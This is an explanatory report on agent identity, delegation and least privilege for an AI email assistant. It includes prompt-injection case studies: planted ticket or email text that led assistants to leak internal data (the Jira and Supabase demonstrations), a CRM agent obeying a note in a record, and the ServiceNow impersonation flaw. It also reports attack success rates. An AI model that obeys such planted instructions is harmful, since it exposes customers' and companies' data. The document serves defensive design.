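These cases bear on a disagreement about what an agent's credential should represent. One view is that each agent needs its own identity. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises comments on a separate NIST request about agent security, in which Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation all wanted identities for agents, with scoped permissions and fast revocation. Okta sells identity management and would gain from a new class of account, but the argument does not depend on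 that interest. If agents share a key, a company cannot withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others. However, a separate identity does not record who asked for an action.

In the second position, an agent's authority comes from its user. South calls for delegation to replace impersonation, and describes a "delegated user sub-identity" that derives the agent's authority from the user's session. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), an academic paper South also led, proposes one token for the user, one for the agent and a third that refers to the other two and records what the user has delegated to the agent. A service can then check who gave the authority, which agent received it and what limits apply.

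An agent that gets its whole identity from a session cannot work without one. South recognises this and notes that an agent may switch between working on its own and acting for a user. The example company's assistant does so every day, handling mail as itself overnight and for Nora during office hours.

The third position, which NIST has adopted, binds the two together. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of "the user or system operating the agent". The words "or system" allow for the 3 a.m. message, which no user is behind. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which Booth (2026) and three co-authors published on 27 October, takes the same approach. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026), the ten tenets treat an agent as distinct from the people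 and systems it works for, but traceable to whoever launched it.

The combined position is the most convincing for a business assistant because it covers both daytime and overnight work. The sample token implements it with the `sub` and `act` claims. At night, the token would name only the assistant, and a separate record would name the employee responsible for it.

The drawback is that every receiving system has to handle both names, and many older ones accept only a username and password or a fixed key. South suggests a gateway, a program in front of the older system that reads the detailed token and swaps it for the credential that system expects. The older system then receives the same login for everyone, so the gateway has to enforce Nora's limits itself, and the older system will not catch its mistakes.

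Otsuka and colleagues doubt that any of this goes far enough. Companies can copy an agent and run many instances at once, and the same agent may respond differently to the same input. A credential can therefore show which agent made a request but cannot guarantee what that agent will do next. They conclude that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles rather than extended from those built for people.

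Part of this applies to the example company. If the vendor replaces the language model behind the assistant, the service identity stays the same, but the assistant's behaviour may change. South's "enhanced service account" partly addresses this by recording the model, provider and version in the agent's token. Much of the rest concerns agents that hand work to one another across organisations. For one company's assistant, the older methods can still control which records a request may touch, whatever the model does.

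### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

Respondents to NIST were also divided on whether to extend existing standards or replace them. Booth and colleagues opened their concept paper to comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026, asking, among other questions, how to handle authority when an agent acts "on behalf of" someone and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports over 600 formal responses.

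Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's work on digital identity, told a conference that most of the emails came with dozens of pages of attachments. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* (2026) reports that he also said the larger camp favoured gradual change. The NCCoE put its summary of the comments on an online resource hub and has set no closing date for further comments.

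The project has not yet produced its main result, a practice guide with example systems built in the centre's laboratory from commercial products. Biometric Update reports that NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten tenets. On 15 September, NIST (2026) published final guidelines on a narrower subject, protecting tokens from theft and misuse.

The IETF's main document on agents is a draft called the Agent Identity Management System, or AIMS. The July version (IETF, 2026) describes how to apply or extend existing standards and where gaps remain, but defines no new protocol. The first version appeared on 2 March. *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* (2026), a post by SecureW2, which sells certificate software, reports that the first version required each agent to carry exactly one identifier and rejected fixed API keys as a form of agent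 identity.

According to IAMDevBox (2026), a blog for identity developers, that version also assigned an OAuth flow to each mode. An agent uses the client credentials grant for its own access. For access on a user's behalf, it uses the flow in which the user signs in and approves, and an added check confirms that the software collecting the token is the software that started the request. The example company's assistant would use both flows under one identifier.

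*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) set out the fourth version of AIMS on 6 July. By 9 September the IETF's WIMSE working group, which works on identity for running software, had adopted it and replaced it with a group draft. The text is now the group's shared work, but as a draft it may still change. The Identity Assertion grant is also unfinished, and in August NIST still listed it among emerging standards.

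The example company can use delegation without waiting for these drafts where its systems accept tokens from one authorisation server, since token exchange has been a standard since 2020. Elsewhere, its options depend on its vendors. IAMDevBox cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source connectors built on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of linking language models to other software. Of these, 53% relied on fixed API keys and 8.5% used OAuth. A fixed key has no field for Nora's name, so a company that wants delegation needs to check before buying a connector whether the system behind it will accept a token that names both the assistant and the person.

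## When a stranger's email makes use of the assistant's permissions

A customer who emails the support address has no rights in the company's systems, but the assistant acts on her message with its own permissions or an employee's. This can make the assistant a confused deputy, a term from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper about a compiler.

### The compiler and the billing file

Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers who ran its compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also gathered statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare gave it a permission, called the home files license, to write to any file in SYSX.

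The directory also held the billing records. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let it overwrite the records, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license, and no way to indicate which it was using to open a given file. He could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare added the license. Checking file names would not have solved the problem. Refusing every file in SYSX would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there, and a list of sensitive files would have needed constant updating.

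An email assistant can go wrong in the same way, with no change to its software, as soon as an administrator adds "edit contacts" to its permissions.

### An argument with four premises

At the example company, the sender supplies a message instead of a file name. Whatever she can get the assistant to do in the four systems is pure gain, and an attempt costs her one email. The argument that this endangers the company has four premises:

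1. Anyone can write to the support mailbox.
2. The language model cannot reliably separate instructions from content.
3. The service identity holds rights that the sender lacks.
4. The receiving systems check only the service identity.

If all four are true, some strangers will get the assistant to use permissions they don't have. If a company makes any one of the four false, that conclusion no longer follows.

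### Who can put text in front of the assistant

A company can restrict who writes in, as Jitterbit does for meeting notes. The example company could have its assistant ignore mail from any address missing from the CRM. That would turn away new customers, and it would not stop an attacker who controls a known contact's account. *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a partner firm's mailbox and files requests as a trusted contact.

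A stranger's email can also reach the assistant of a developer who never opens the support mailbox. Willison (2025) notes that companies often connect Zendesk, a customer support product, to Jira, Atlassian's system for tracking work, so that a support email automatically becomes a Jira ticket. He was commenting on a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a programmer's coding assistant read such a ticket. Kim and colleagues describe an attacker who has no access to the agent itself, but can alter what it reads, as highly constrained yet highly realistic.

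### How often models obey planted instructions

Language models have become much better at separating instructions from content, and arguably they now do it well enough. Willison (2026) reports on a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and try to extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The assistant ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had a few rules against acting on the content of emails.

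The developers' own tests gave similar results. In the test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an automated attacker planted instructions in outside material, and the model failed to resist 0.21% of the attacks. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a benchmark of 1,804 attacks that the security testing company Gray Swan selected from its public competitions. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. The rate was 0.0% in scenarios where the model calls tools, as an email assistant does.

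Stronger attackers succeed much more often. OpenAI reports that its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human attackers. In Anthropic's card, an attacker that Gray Swan had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test made 200 attempts at each. It succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, or 12.80% when Anthropic turned on a filter that checks incoming material for planted instructions. Someone emailing a boiler repair firm would not have had that practice, and coding tasks differ from customer mail. Still, a near-zero score against a fixed set of attacks does not show what a determined attacker could do.

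The score can also change with the test. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported a 2.0% attack success rate after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model on a version of the test with nine more scenarios, 670 more attacks and some changes to the set-up. AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024, is now mainly of historical interest, and OpenAI has dropped its older connector tests because recent models pass nearly all of them.

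Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and two government institutes. In it, 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and some attacks succeeded against every model. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant's final answer gave the user no sign of it. One scenario used a marketing email to make an assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and omit it from its summary. Participants could see the preceding conversation and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

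A buyer also has to know which model reads the mail. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the best model from another company had a 9.2% failure rate after 15 attempts, and most had between 24% and 53%. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)*, a leaderboard for attacks sent by email, has only 50 cases, so its lowest score of 2% is one successful attack. The product's name may not tell the buyer which model is answering, because an older model can take over when Anthropic's safety classifiers flag a request to Fable 5.1. The stronger coding attacker succeeded only through that older model, and never in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered directly.

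| Reported by | Test | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Public competition | Claude Opus 4.5 (lowest) to Gemini 2.5 Pro (highest) | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| Wizwand | Injection by email, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (lowest) to GPT-5.3-Codex (highest) | 2% to 20% of cases |
| TechRepublic | OpenAI's automated attacks, August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% of attempts |
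| OpenAI | OpenAI's automated attacks, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% of attempts |
| Anthropic | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Anthropic | Attacker trained on the coding scenarios | Claude Fable 5.1, without the filter | 56.87% of attempts |

Attackers can also try many times. If each attempt independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.0021)ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 330 emails. At that rate, the 6,000 emails in Irarrázaval's challenge would have produced about 13 successes, but none succeeded. The models and attackers differed, so neither figure predicts what the example company would face.

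Reco, a security vendor, describes a CRM agent running on Claude Fable 5 that followed a note in one customer's record and looked up another company's deals, although its instructions told it to treat such notes as data. The best current models rarely obey planted text, but they still can. Willison draws a similar conclusion from the failed challenge and still advises against production systems in which an injection could do irreversible damage.

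### Borrowing an employee's rights

It is not enough for a company to try to avoid the third premise by having the assistant work only under delegation from the employee who asks for help. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger of the security company Cato Networks showed why in June 2025, in a demonstration on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk product.

An outsider filed a ticket through the customer portal. A support engineer later processed it with an AI assistant that reached Jira through Atlassian's connector. The assistant followed instructions in the ticket, using the engineer's permissions to fetch internal data and write it into the ticket, where the outsider could read it. The outsider never used the connector. Checking the engineer's rights would not have prevented this, because the engineer was allowed to see the data.

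Waizel and colleagues present this as a pattern found wherever an assistant processes outsiders' text, not as a flaw in one vendor's product. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* includes no reply from Atlassian. Cato recommends a rule that blocks or flags any call to create, add or edit something through such a connector, and sells a product that can enforce it. Blocking these calls would have kept the data out of the ticket, but it would also stop the example company's assistant from opening tickets.

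The third premise therefore needs slightly broader wording: the assistant has rights that the sender lacks, whichever identity it works under. Narrowing the assistant's grant reduces those rights but cannot remove them, since the assistant serves every customer. It may also achieve little if the assistant can call on other agents. In Contact Center Pipeline's *CRM AI's Hidden Security Risks*, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni describes CRM platforms on which a basic agent that lacks a tool can ask a more powerful agent for help. Instructions in a support ticket could then reach the powerful agent through the basic one.

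### A database that checked the wrong account

Some systems check more than whether a program may connect. A database can use row-level security, a set of rules that determine which rows each account may see. A 2025 demonstration by General Analysis shows why the fourth premise may hold even with such rules. The researchers used Supabase, a database platform that AI assistants can query through a connector.

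Pomerium, a security vendor, describes three roles in the demonstration. A customer could create only their own tickets and messages. A human support agent could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. A developer's AI coding assistant, Cursor, connected through an account called service_role, which could run any query on any table. Willison (2025) explains that this account bypasses all row-level security, and that the assistant used it while reading messages written by customers. When the developer asked for the latest tickets, instructions planted in those messages could make the assistant copy private data into a message the attacker could see. The database would have blocked the human support agent from doing the same.

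Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) disputes part of this, saying that the company's connector does not bypass row-level security, which stays fully enforced, although the connector may run with higher privileges, as it did here. That defence supports the fourth premise, because the database applied its rules to the account that the assistant presented, and those rules did not limit that account. The request did not indicate that a customer had written the text behind it.

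Supabase also reported that no customer had suffered a leak this way. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using classifiers to spot dangerous content, and found that both reduced the risk without removing it. In an earlier reply on Hacker News, the company complained that General Analysis had not followed its disclosure process or answered its messages. Supabase's main advice is never to connect an AI agent directly to production data, the live records of a business. Developers testing software can follow that advice, but an email assistant needs live customer records to do its job.

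### Sending the requester's standing with the request

Hardy's paper points to a remedy that works even when the model has followed planted instructions. With each request, the company sends a record of what it allows to be done for the requester and how well it has confirmed the requester's identity, and the receiving system checks both.

Tymshare's first remedy was to let the compiler choose, for each file, between the license and the customer's authority. If the compiler used the customer's authority for debugging output, the operating system would refuse to open the billing file. Hardy found that some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and he came to prefer capabilities. A capability both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file, but cannot give it one for the billing file without having one.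 An access token that covers one named booking is much like a capability.

For a request to move a visit, the check could work as follows:

1. Before the model reads the message, ordinary software records who appears to have written it and whether the company has confirmed that.
2. The authorisation server issues tokens limited to what that customer may have done: reading her own contact record, seeing when technicians are free, and moving her own visit.
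3. The CRM and the calendar check each request against those limits, whatever else the service identity could do.

The model must not set the requester's standing itself, because text in the message could lead it to choose a higher one. Tokens must also identify both the author of the text and the employee who started the task. If Nora Pell asks the assistant to deal with the customer's message and the token names only her, the system has the same weakness as the one in the Jira demonstration. The request should succeed only if both Nora's rights and the customer's standing allow it, so the customer's standing becomes one more set in the overlap that defines effective permission.

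Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a control on an agent's tools that blocked a replay of the Supabase attack, though the control's developer ran the test. Business systems may be harder to adapt because many record permissions for employees but not for customers. The example company would probably need a gateway in front of its CRM to apply the limits. The limits would also block some legitimate work. If Nora wanted to free a slot for the customer by asking a neighbour to swap, the assistant could not look up the neighbour while handling that email, and Nora would have to do it in a separate task.

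### An email address in place of a login

A check on a requester's rights is only as reliable as the evidence of who the requester is. ServiceNow, whose platform runs companies' help desks and other internal services, got this wrong in software that connected outside chat programs and agents to its own AI agents.

According to AppOmni, where Costello found the flaw, ServiceNow had shipped those connections with the same fixed secret for every customer. Anyone who presented the secret could claim to be an employee by giving the employee's email address, without a password or a second proof of identity. ServiceNow then treated the conversation as that employee's. By AppOmni's account, this alone would have let an attacker do little more than send misleading messages to support staff. An AI agent made the flaw far more serious. Costello impersonated an administrator and had an agent create a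 new account with full administrator rights. He did not need to plant instructions in anything the agent read, because the agent was carrying out what appeared to be an administrator's request.

According to ServiceNow's description, which INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) reproduces, the flaw let an unauthenticated user impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. AppOmni reported it on 23 October 2025. ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, supplied patches for others, and disclosed the flaw in January 2026. CyberScoop reports that ServiceNow told customers it had no evidence of exploitation before the fix.

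The example company's assistant uses a milder form of the same shortcut when it identifies a customer by the sender's address. It could treat the sender as unconfirmed until she signs in to a customer portal or enters a code sent to the phone number in her contact record. Until then, the assistant could open a ticket but not change a booking.

### What the check stops at the example company

| Situation | Service identity checked | Requester's standing checked too |
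|---|---|---|
| A customer's email leads the assistant to look up another customer | CRM returns the record | CRM refuses |
| A customer's email leads the assistant to move another customer's visit | Calendar makes the change | Calendar refuses |
| A confirmed customer asks to move her own visit | Calendar makes the change | Calendar makes the change |
| A customer's email leads the assistant to promise her a free repair | Reply goes out | Reply goes out |
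| A sales manager entitled to see all contacts asks for a full copy | CRM returns 50,000 records | CRM returns 50,000 records |

The first two refusals do not depend on how well the model resists planted instructions. They also prevent the assistant from reading the other customer's record in the CRM and then sending it in a reply, because the CRM never returns that record.

The reply promising a free repair gets through because the customer is entitled to a reply, and the harm is in the promise. An impostor with access to both a customer's mailbox and her phone would also get through and could reschedule her visit. Someone who steals one of the assistant's tokens can use whatever permissions that token carries without sending an email.

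If the sales manager is about to join a competitor and wants the customer list, the problem differs from the confused deputy. He has the right to see every contact, so an authorization check correctly allows his request. The company can still require a second person to approve bulk exports, or leave exports out of the assistant's permissions, because both measures apply even when the requester is authorized.

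## Least privilege for an account that chooses its own steps

Leaving bulk export out of the assistant's permissions applies the principle of least privilege. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. Control AC-6 in NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, requires organisations to allow users, and processes acting for them, only the access that their assigned tasks require.

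The job of Hardy's compiler was one compilation. An assistant's job could be all support work or a single customer's request, and what the company has to do depends heavily on which definition it chooses.

### Three readings of "least"

Least privilege can mean the smallest standing grant, where the company lists every permission the assistant ever needs, grants only those and leaves them in place. Most business software supports this, and most of the settings below achieve it.

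Under a stricter reading of least privilege, the assistant gets only the access each task needs. While it handles one customer's email, it can open that customer's record and no other. Standard OAuth scopes cannot express this limit. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope names a kind of operation, such as listing contacts, and that the server cannot distinguish one action within that scope from another.

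The last reading asks for the shortest time, so that a permission exists only during the minutes in which the assistant uses it.

A company can satisfy one reading of least privilege and fail another. A token that never expires lasts too long even if it covers only one named booking, and a ten-minute token is far too broad if it covers all 50,000 contacts. *CreepScope* (2026) makes a related distinction between authorising each call and keeping to least privilege over an agent's whole lifecycle. The example company could check every CRM lookup, find each one justified, and still leave the assistant able to read the CRM long after the last job that needed it.

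### Computing the excess

Excess privilege is the part of the grant, G, that the work doesn't need. If N is the set of pairs of operation and record that the work needs, the excess is G − N. Suppose the example company accepted the broad setting in three of its systems.

| | Granted | Needed | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes, for all support work | 401 | 1 | 400 (99.8%) |
| Calendars, for all support work | 400 | 10 | 390 (97.5%) |
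| CRM contacts, for one message | 50,000 | 1 | 49,999 (99.998%) |

Restricting the assistant to one mailbox and ten calendars removes the excess access in the first two rows. The excess CRM access remains because any customer may write in.

The gap between the access granted and the access needed is wider when time is included. If the assistant handles 100 support messages a day and needs one contact for two minutes each time, it needs 200 contact-minutes of access a day. A standing grant to 50,000 contacts provides 72 million (50,000 × 1,440), which is 360,000 times as much.

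These counts weight all records equally, although the HR manager's mailbox is more sensitive than the one for parcel deliveries. They also don't distinguish between operations, and an unneeded right to delete a contact is worse than an unneeded right to read it. They are still useful for comparing two settings in the same system.

### Mail

In Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service, an administrator can restrict an application permission to named mailboxes. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains the current method. The administrator defines a set of mailboxes, here only the support mailbox, registers a pointer to the assistant's service principal, and assigns the roles for reading and sending mail over that set. Restricting the sending role this way prevents the assistant from sending mail as other employees. Microsoft's *Limiting application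 permissions to specific Exchange Online mailboxes using Application Access Policies* covers an older feature with a similar function and advises against using it for new configurations.

The new roles add to any permissions the assistant already has. If an administrator has also approved organisation-wide mail access in Entra ID, the assistant can still read all 401 mailboxes despite the restricted role. This is easy to miss because Microsoft's command for testing the new roles ignores permissions granted in Entra ID. The administrator has to remove the organisation-wide approval, wait up to two hours for Exchange's cached permissions to expire, and then test the restriction by trying to open a mailbox outside the role's scope with the assistant's credential.

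A cautious company may want the assistant to draft replies and a clerk to send them. Microsoft's roles allow this because the permission to create and change mail does not include sending. However, the same permission lets the assistant delete messages.

According to Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mail and calendars, a program needs Gmail's compose scope to write drafts, and that scope also lets it send. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope possible, but following that advice would not stop an assistant that drafts in Gmail from sending. A company could instead give the assistant read-only access to the mailbox and have it save its draft in the ticket, for a clerk to copy and send.

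An assistant that only sorts mail by sender and subject needs less access. Gmail has a metadata scope that leaves out message bodies, according to *Gmail, Calendar, and Drive permissions*, a reference list of scopes. Exchange has a comparable role that also excludes attachments.

Google's sensitivity labels are a poor guide to which permissions need care here. Its *Restricted Scopes* lists Gmail's read-only, metadata and compose scopes but not the send-only scope. For the example company, sending a customer a wrong message may do more harm than reading the support mailbox unnecessarily.

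### Tickets, contacts and calendars

Ticketing systems usually set permissions by project. In Jira, for example, an administrator can give the assistant's account a role in the support project that allows it to view, create and comment on tickets but not delete them. The account should have no role in the HR and IT projects. The administrator also has to check those projects' permissions, because a project that is open to any signed-in user is open to the assistant too.

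Salesforce limits access at three levels. Object permissions determine whether the account can read, create, edit or delete contacts. Field-level security can hide credit notes and make the phone number the only field the assistant may change. Sharing rules determine which records the account can see. All three depend on the assistant having its own user record. Sharing rules cannot reduce the 50,000 contacts the account can see, but field-level security can limit what it sees in each one.

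For calendars, the main choice is between free/busy times and full event details. To find a slot, the assistant needs to know that a technician is busy at two o'clock, but not that he is at the dentist. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) maps Google Calendar's 17 scopes, which include separate ones for free/busy times and for calendars that the program created itself. With those two, the assistant could check when technicians are free and write visits to its own calendar, which the technicians view next to their personal ones.

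A connector may require more access than its task needs. Nylas lists the scope for reading whole calendars as its requirement for free/busy lookups. In Exchange Online, the calendar roles that an administrator can restrict to named mailboxes are Calendars.Read and Calendars.ReadWrite, and both give access to the events themselves.

| System | Setting to avoid | Narrowest workable setting | Access beyond one customer's visit |
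|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online mail | Organisation-wide permission to read and send | Reading and sending roles restricted to the support mailbox | All support mail; replies to any address |
| Gmail | Domain-wide delegation with a broad mail scope | Read-only and send scopes, approved for the support mailbox alone | All support mail; replies to any address |
| Ticketing | A role in every project | View, create and comment in the support project | All support tickets |
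| Salesforce | An administrator's or manager's login | Own user; reads selected contact fields and edits only the phone number | Selected fields of 50,000 contacts |
| Google Calendar | Full access to all calendars | Free/busy times for ten technicians; write access to a visits calendar | All technicians' visits |
| Exchange Online calendar | Organisation-wide read and write role | The same role restricted to ten technicians | All events of ten technicians |

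The last column cannot be emptied with these settings, because they fix a standing grant and the customer changes with every message.

### One account or several

The company could also split the remaining permissions between accounts, most simply one that reads and one that writes. Microsoft (2026) notes that a misconfigured permission may do more harm with an agent than with an ordinary service account, because an agent can work across several systems in one workflow. Separate accounts limit that harm only if the assistant can't freely combine them.

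| Arrangement | Someone steals one account's secret | An email contains planted instructions |
|---|---|---|
| One account | Reads and changes data in all four systems | Can use all 16 flows |
| Reading and writing accounts, both available to the same model | Reads everything and changes nothing, or writes with little to read | Can use all 16 flows |
| Reading and writing accounts in separate programs, with a fixed form between them | Same as in the row above | Can alter only what the form carries |

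In the middle row, the split helps against theft but not against prompt injection, since the model that reads the hostile email can use both accounts. In the bottom row, the program that reads mail fills in a form with the customer's number, the requested week and the type of request. The writing program checks those values, searches for nothing else, and builds its reply from a template. Planted text could put the wrong week on the form, but the form has no field for another customer's credit notes. A free-text field would make it possible to leak them if its contents could reach a reply.

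This arrangement has drawbacks. The templates don't cover unusual questions, so more mail goes to the clerks. Administrators have up to eight sets of permissions to maintain instead of four, and an investigator has to match the records of two accounts. Despite its name, the writing account can also read some data. In Salesforce, permission to edit contacts requires permission to read them, and the Exchange role for writing calendar events also allows reading them.

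Dividing accounts by job takes less work. A separate nightly program with its own account could update phone numbers, so the assistant that reschedules visits would no longer have surplus data flows into the CRM.

Separate accounts can still give broad access when combined. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking, before deployment, how permissions spread over several agents could combine, so that a company knows which combinations need an approval step or a redesign. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes that company policy prohibit risky combinations. At the example company, such a rule could prevent a task from sending email outside the company once it has read more than one customer's record.

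### Permissions that depend on the plan

The minimum permissions an assistant needs depend on the steps the model picks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a November survey, concludes that least privilege has to begin with the choice of plan.

In one example, a user asks an agent to prepare a report. One plan processes approved records locally, while another retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. Both produce an adequate report. The agent may need every permission it requests for the second plan, but a system that grants exactly those permissions would still grant far more than the task requires.

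The email assistant has similar choices when a customer gives no booking number. It can search the CRM by the sender's address, which returns one contact. Searching by surname or through old tickets reads more records and may find the same booking.

Zhou and Zhang express the goal in a short formula. Let g be the goal, Π_q(g) the set of plans that reach it with at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the current grant. The agent should look for

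π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G,

which means a good enough plan that fits within the permissions it already has. If several fit, it should weigh how much each one reads and discloses, along with cost and user effort. Only if none fits should it ask for more, offer a reduced result or seek clarification.

Models don't reliably choose the plan that needs the least privilege. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with lower privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases. They attribute this to agents getting no information about privilege while they plan, because the system enforces permissions only when the agent acts. They propose showing the planner how much each permission counts against a plan.

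Sometimes no single plan has the least privilege. One plan may read sensitive data inside the company while another sends less sensitive data to an outside service, and neither set of permissions contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines this problem in published scope tables, including those for Google and Microsoft Graph. When two plans are incomparable, someone has to decide which exposure the company prefers, because the answer can't be calculated from the scopes.

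A credential can also be broader than the plan it is issued for. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent's policy records this correctly, but the system then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail server would accept that credential for sending the summary to Bob too. The example company has the same problem with every reply. The sending permission in the settings table does not limit recipients, so they go unchecked unless a gateway in front of the mail server checks them.

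### Narrowing the grant while the assistant works

According to Noyan, companies typically give an agent every credential its role might need and leave them all in place for every task. Several research systems try to grant permissions task by task instead, and three of them show how this could work and where it fails.

MiniScope, which Zhu and colleagues built at Berkeley with IBM Research, sits between the agent and its services and holds the real credentials, which it does not share with the agent. The agent submits a plan, a list of calls such as "list messages" and "read message". MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers the plan, asks the user to approve any it has not yet been granted, and checks each later call against the approved set. The user can refuse a scope or allow it once, for the session, or always.

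Overlapping scopes make it harder to calculate the least privilege a plan needs. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 API methods are available through more than one branch of the scope hierarchy. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of methods it permits, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that allows every planned call. Suppose a plan reads an event and then changes it. The read-only scope permits three methods, and the editing scope permits eleven, including those three. Choosing the smallest scope for each call separately gives both scopes, with a total weight of 14, but the editing scope alone allows both calls and has a weight of 11.

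Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook, Slack and Google Calendar, using requests written by a language model. It added 1–6% to the agent's running time. When the researchers asked language models to choose the scopes instead, leading commercial models found the smallest set in only 70–83% of cases, and open-source models in 20–34%. These were 2025 models, so newer ones may do better.

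Zhu and colleagues also compared the scopes that the ChatGPT and Claude connectors requested with what their listed functions needed, and found excessive scopes in six cases. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that covered 50 methods when it needed only 32. These scopes allowed it to change and delete mail, although its interface advertised only reading. The vendors may have changed these connectors since December 2025, but a buyer can repeat the comparison with any connector.

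MiniScope can't restrict an agent more finely than the scopes allow. If planted text in an email leads the agent to request deletion rights, the user sees the request and can refuse. But if the agent already has permission to send and planted text changes the recipient, the call stays within the scope and MiniScope allows it.

Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), checks the details of each call as well. Its policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments, such as "send a Slack message only to alice". A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as it learns more during the task. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change adds any permissions. Progent automatically applies changes that only remove permissions, and the rest need approval. A model tricked by planted instructions can therefore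 propose a wider policy but cannot put it into effect by itself.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The attack success rate fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and on a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Both tests automatically approved every request for more permission, to simulate a careless user. When a person reviewed the policies on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the policy changes there were requests for more permission, so the reviewer had little to read.

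The starting rates come from an old model. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation gateway for agents, reports a small AgentDojo test with two 2026 models. None of the 20 attacks succeeded against either model, even without a defence, so the gateway had little to improve. Its strict list of permitted actions also cut the success rate on ordinary tasks from 100% to 80%, because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new payee. An email assistant restricted to a list of known customers would have the same problem with new ones. The remaining reasons for such controls are the rare attack that still succeeds and the model's own mistakes, and a company has to weigh these against the work the controls block every day.

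*Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) describes an authorisation server that decides which tools an agent may use for a task. A trusted program passes the user's original request to the server. When the agent asks for a token, a language model on the server judges whether each requested tool fits the task, and the server issues a token only for those that do.

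For the test, El Helou and colleagues took tools from 12 real connector servers, had GPT-4o write tasks that needed one, two or three of them, and added requests for tools the task did not need. The matcher, also GPT-4o, had to tell these requests from those for tools the task did need.

| Tools the task needs | Correct decisions | Needed tools it approved |
|---|---|---|
| One | 96% | 99% |
| Two | 86% | 82% |
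| Three | 72% | 57% |

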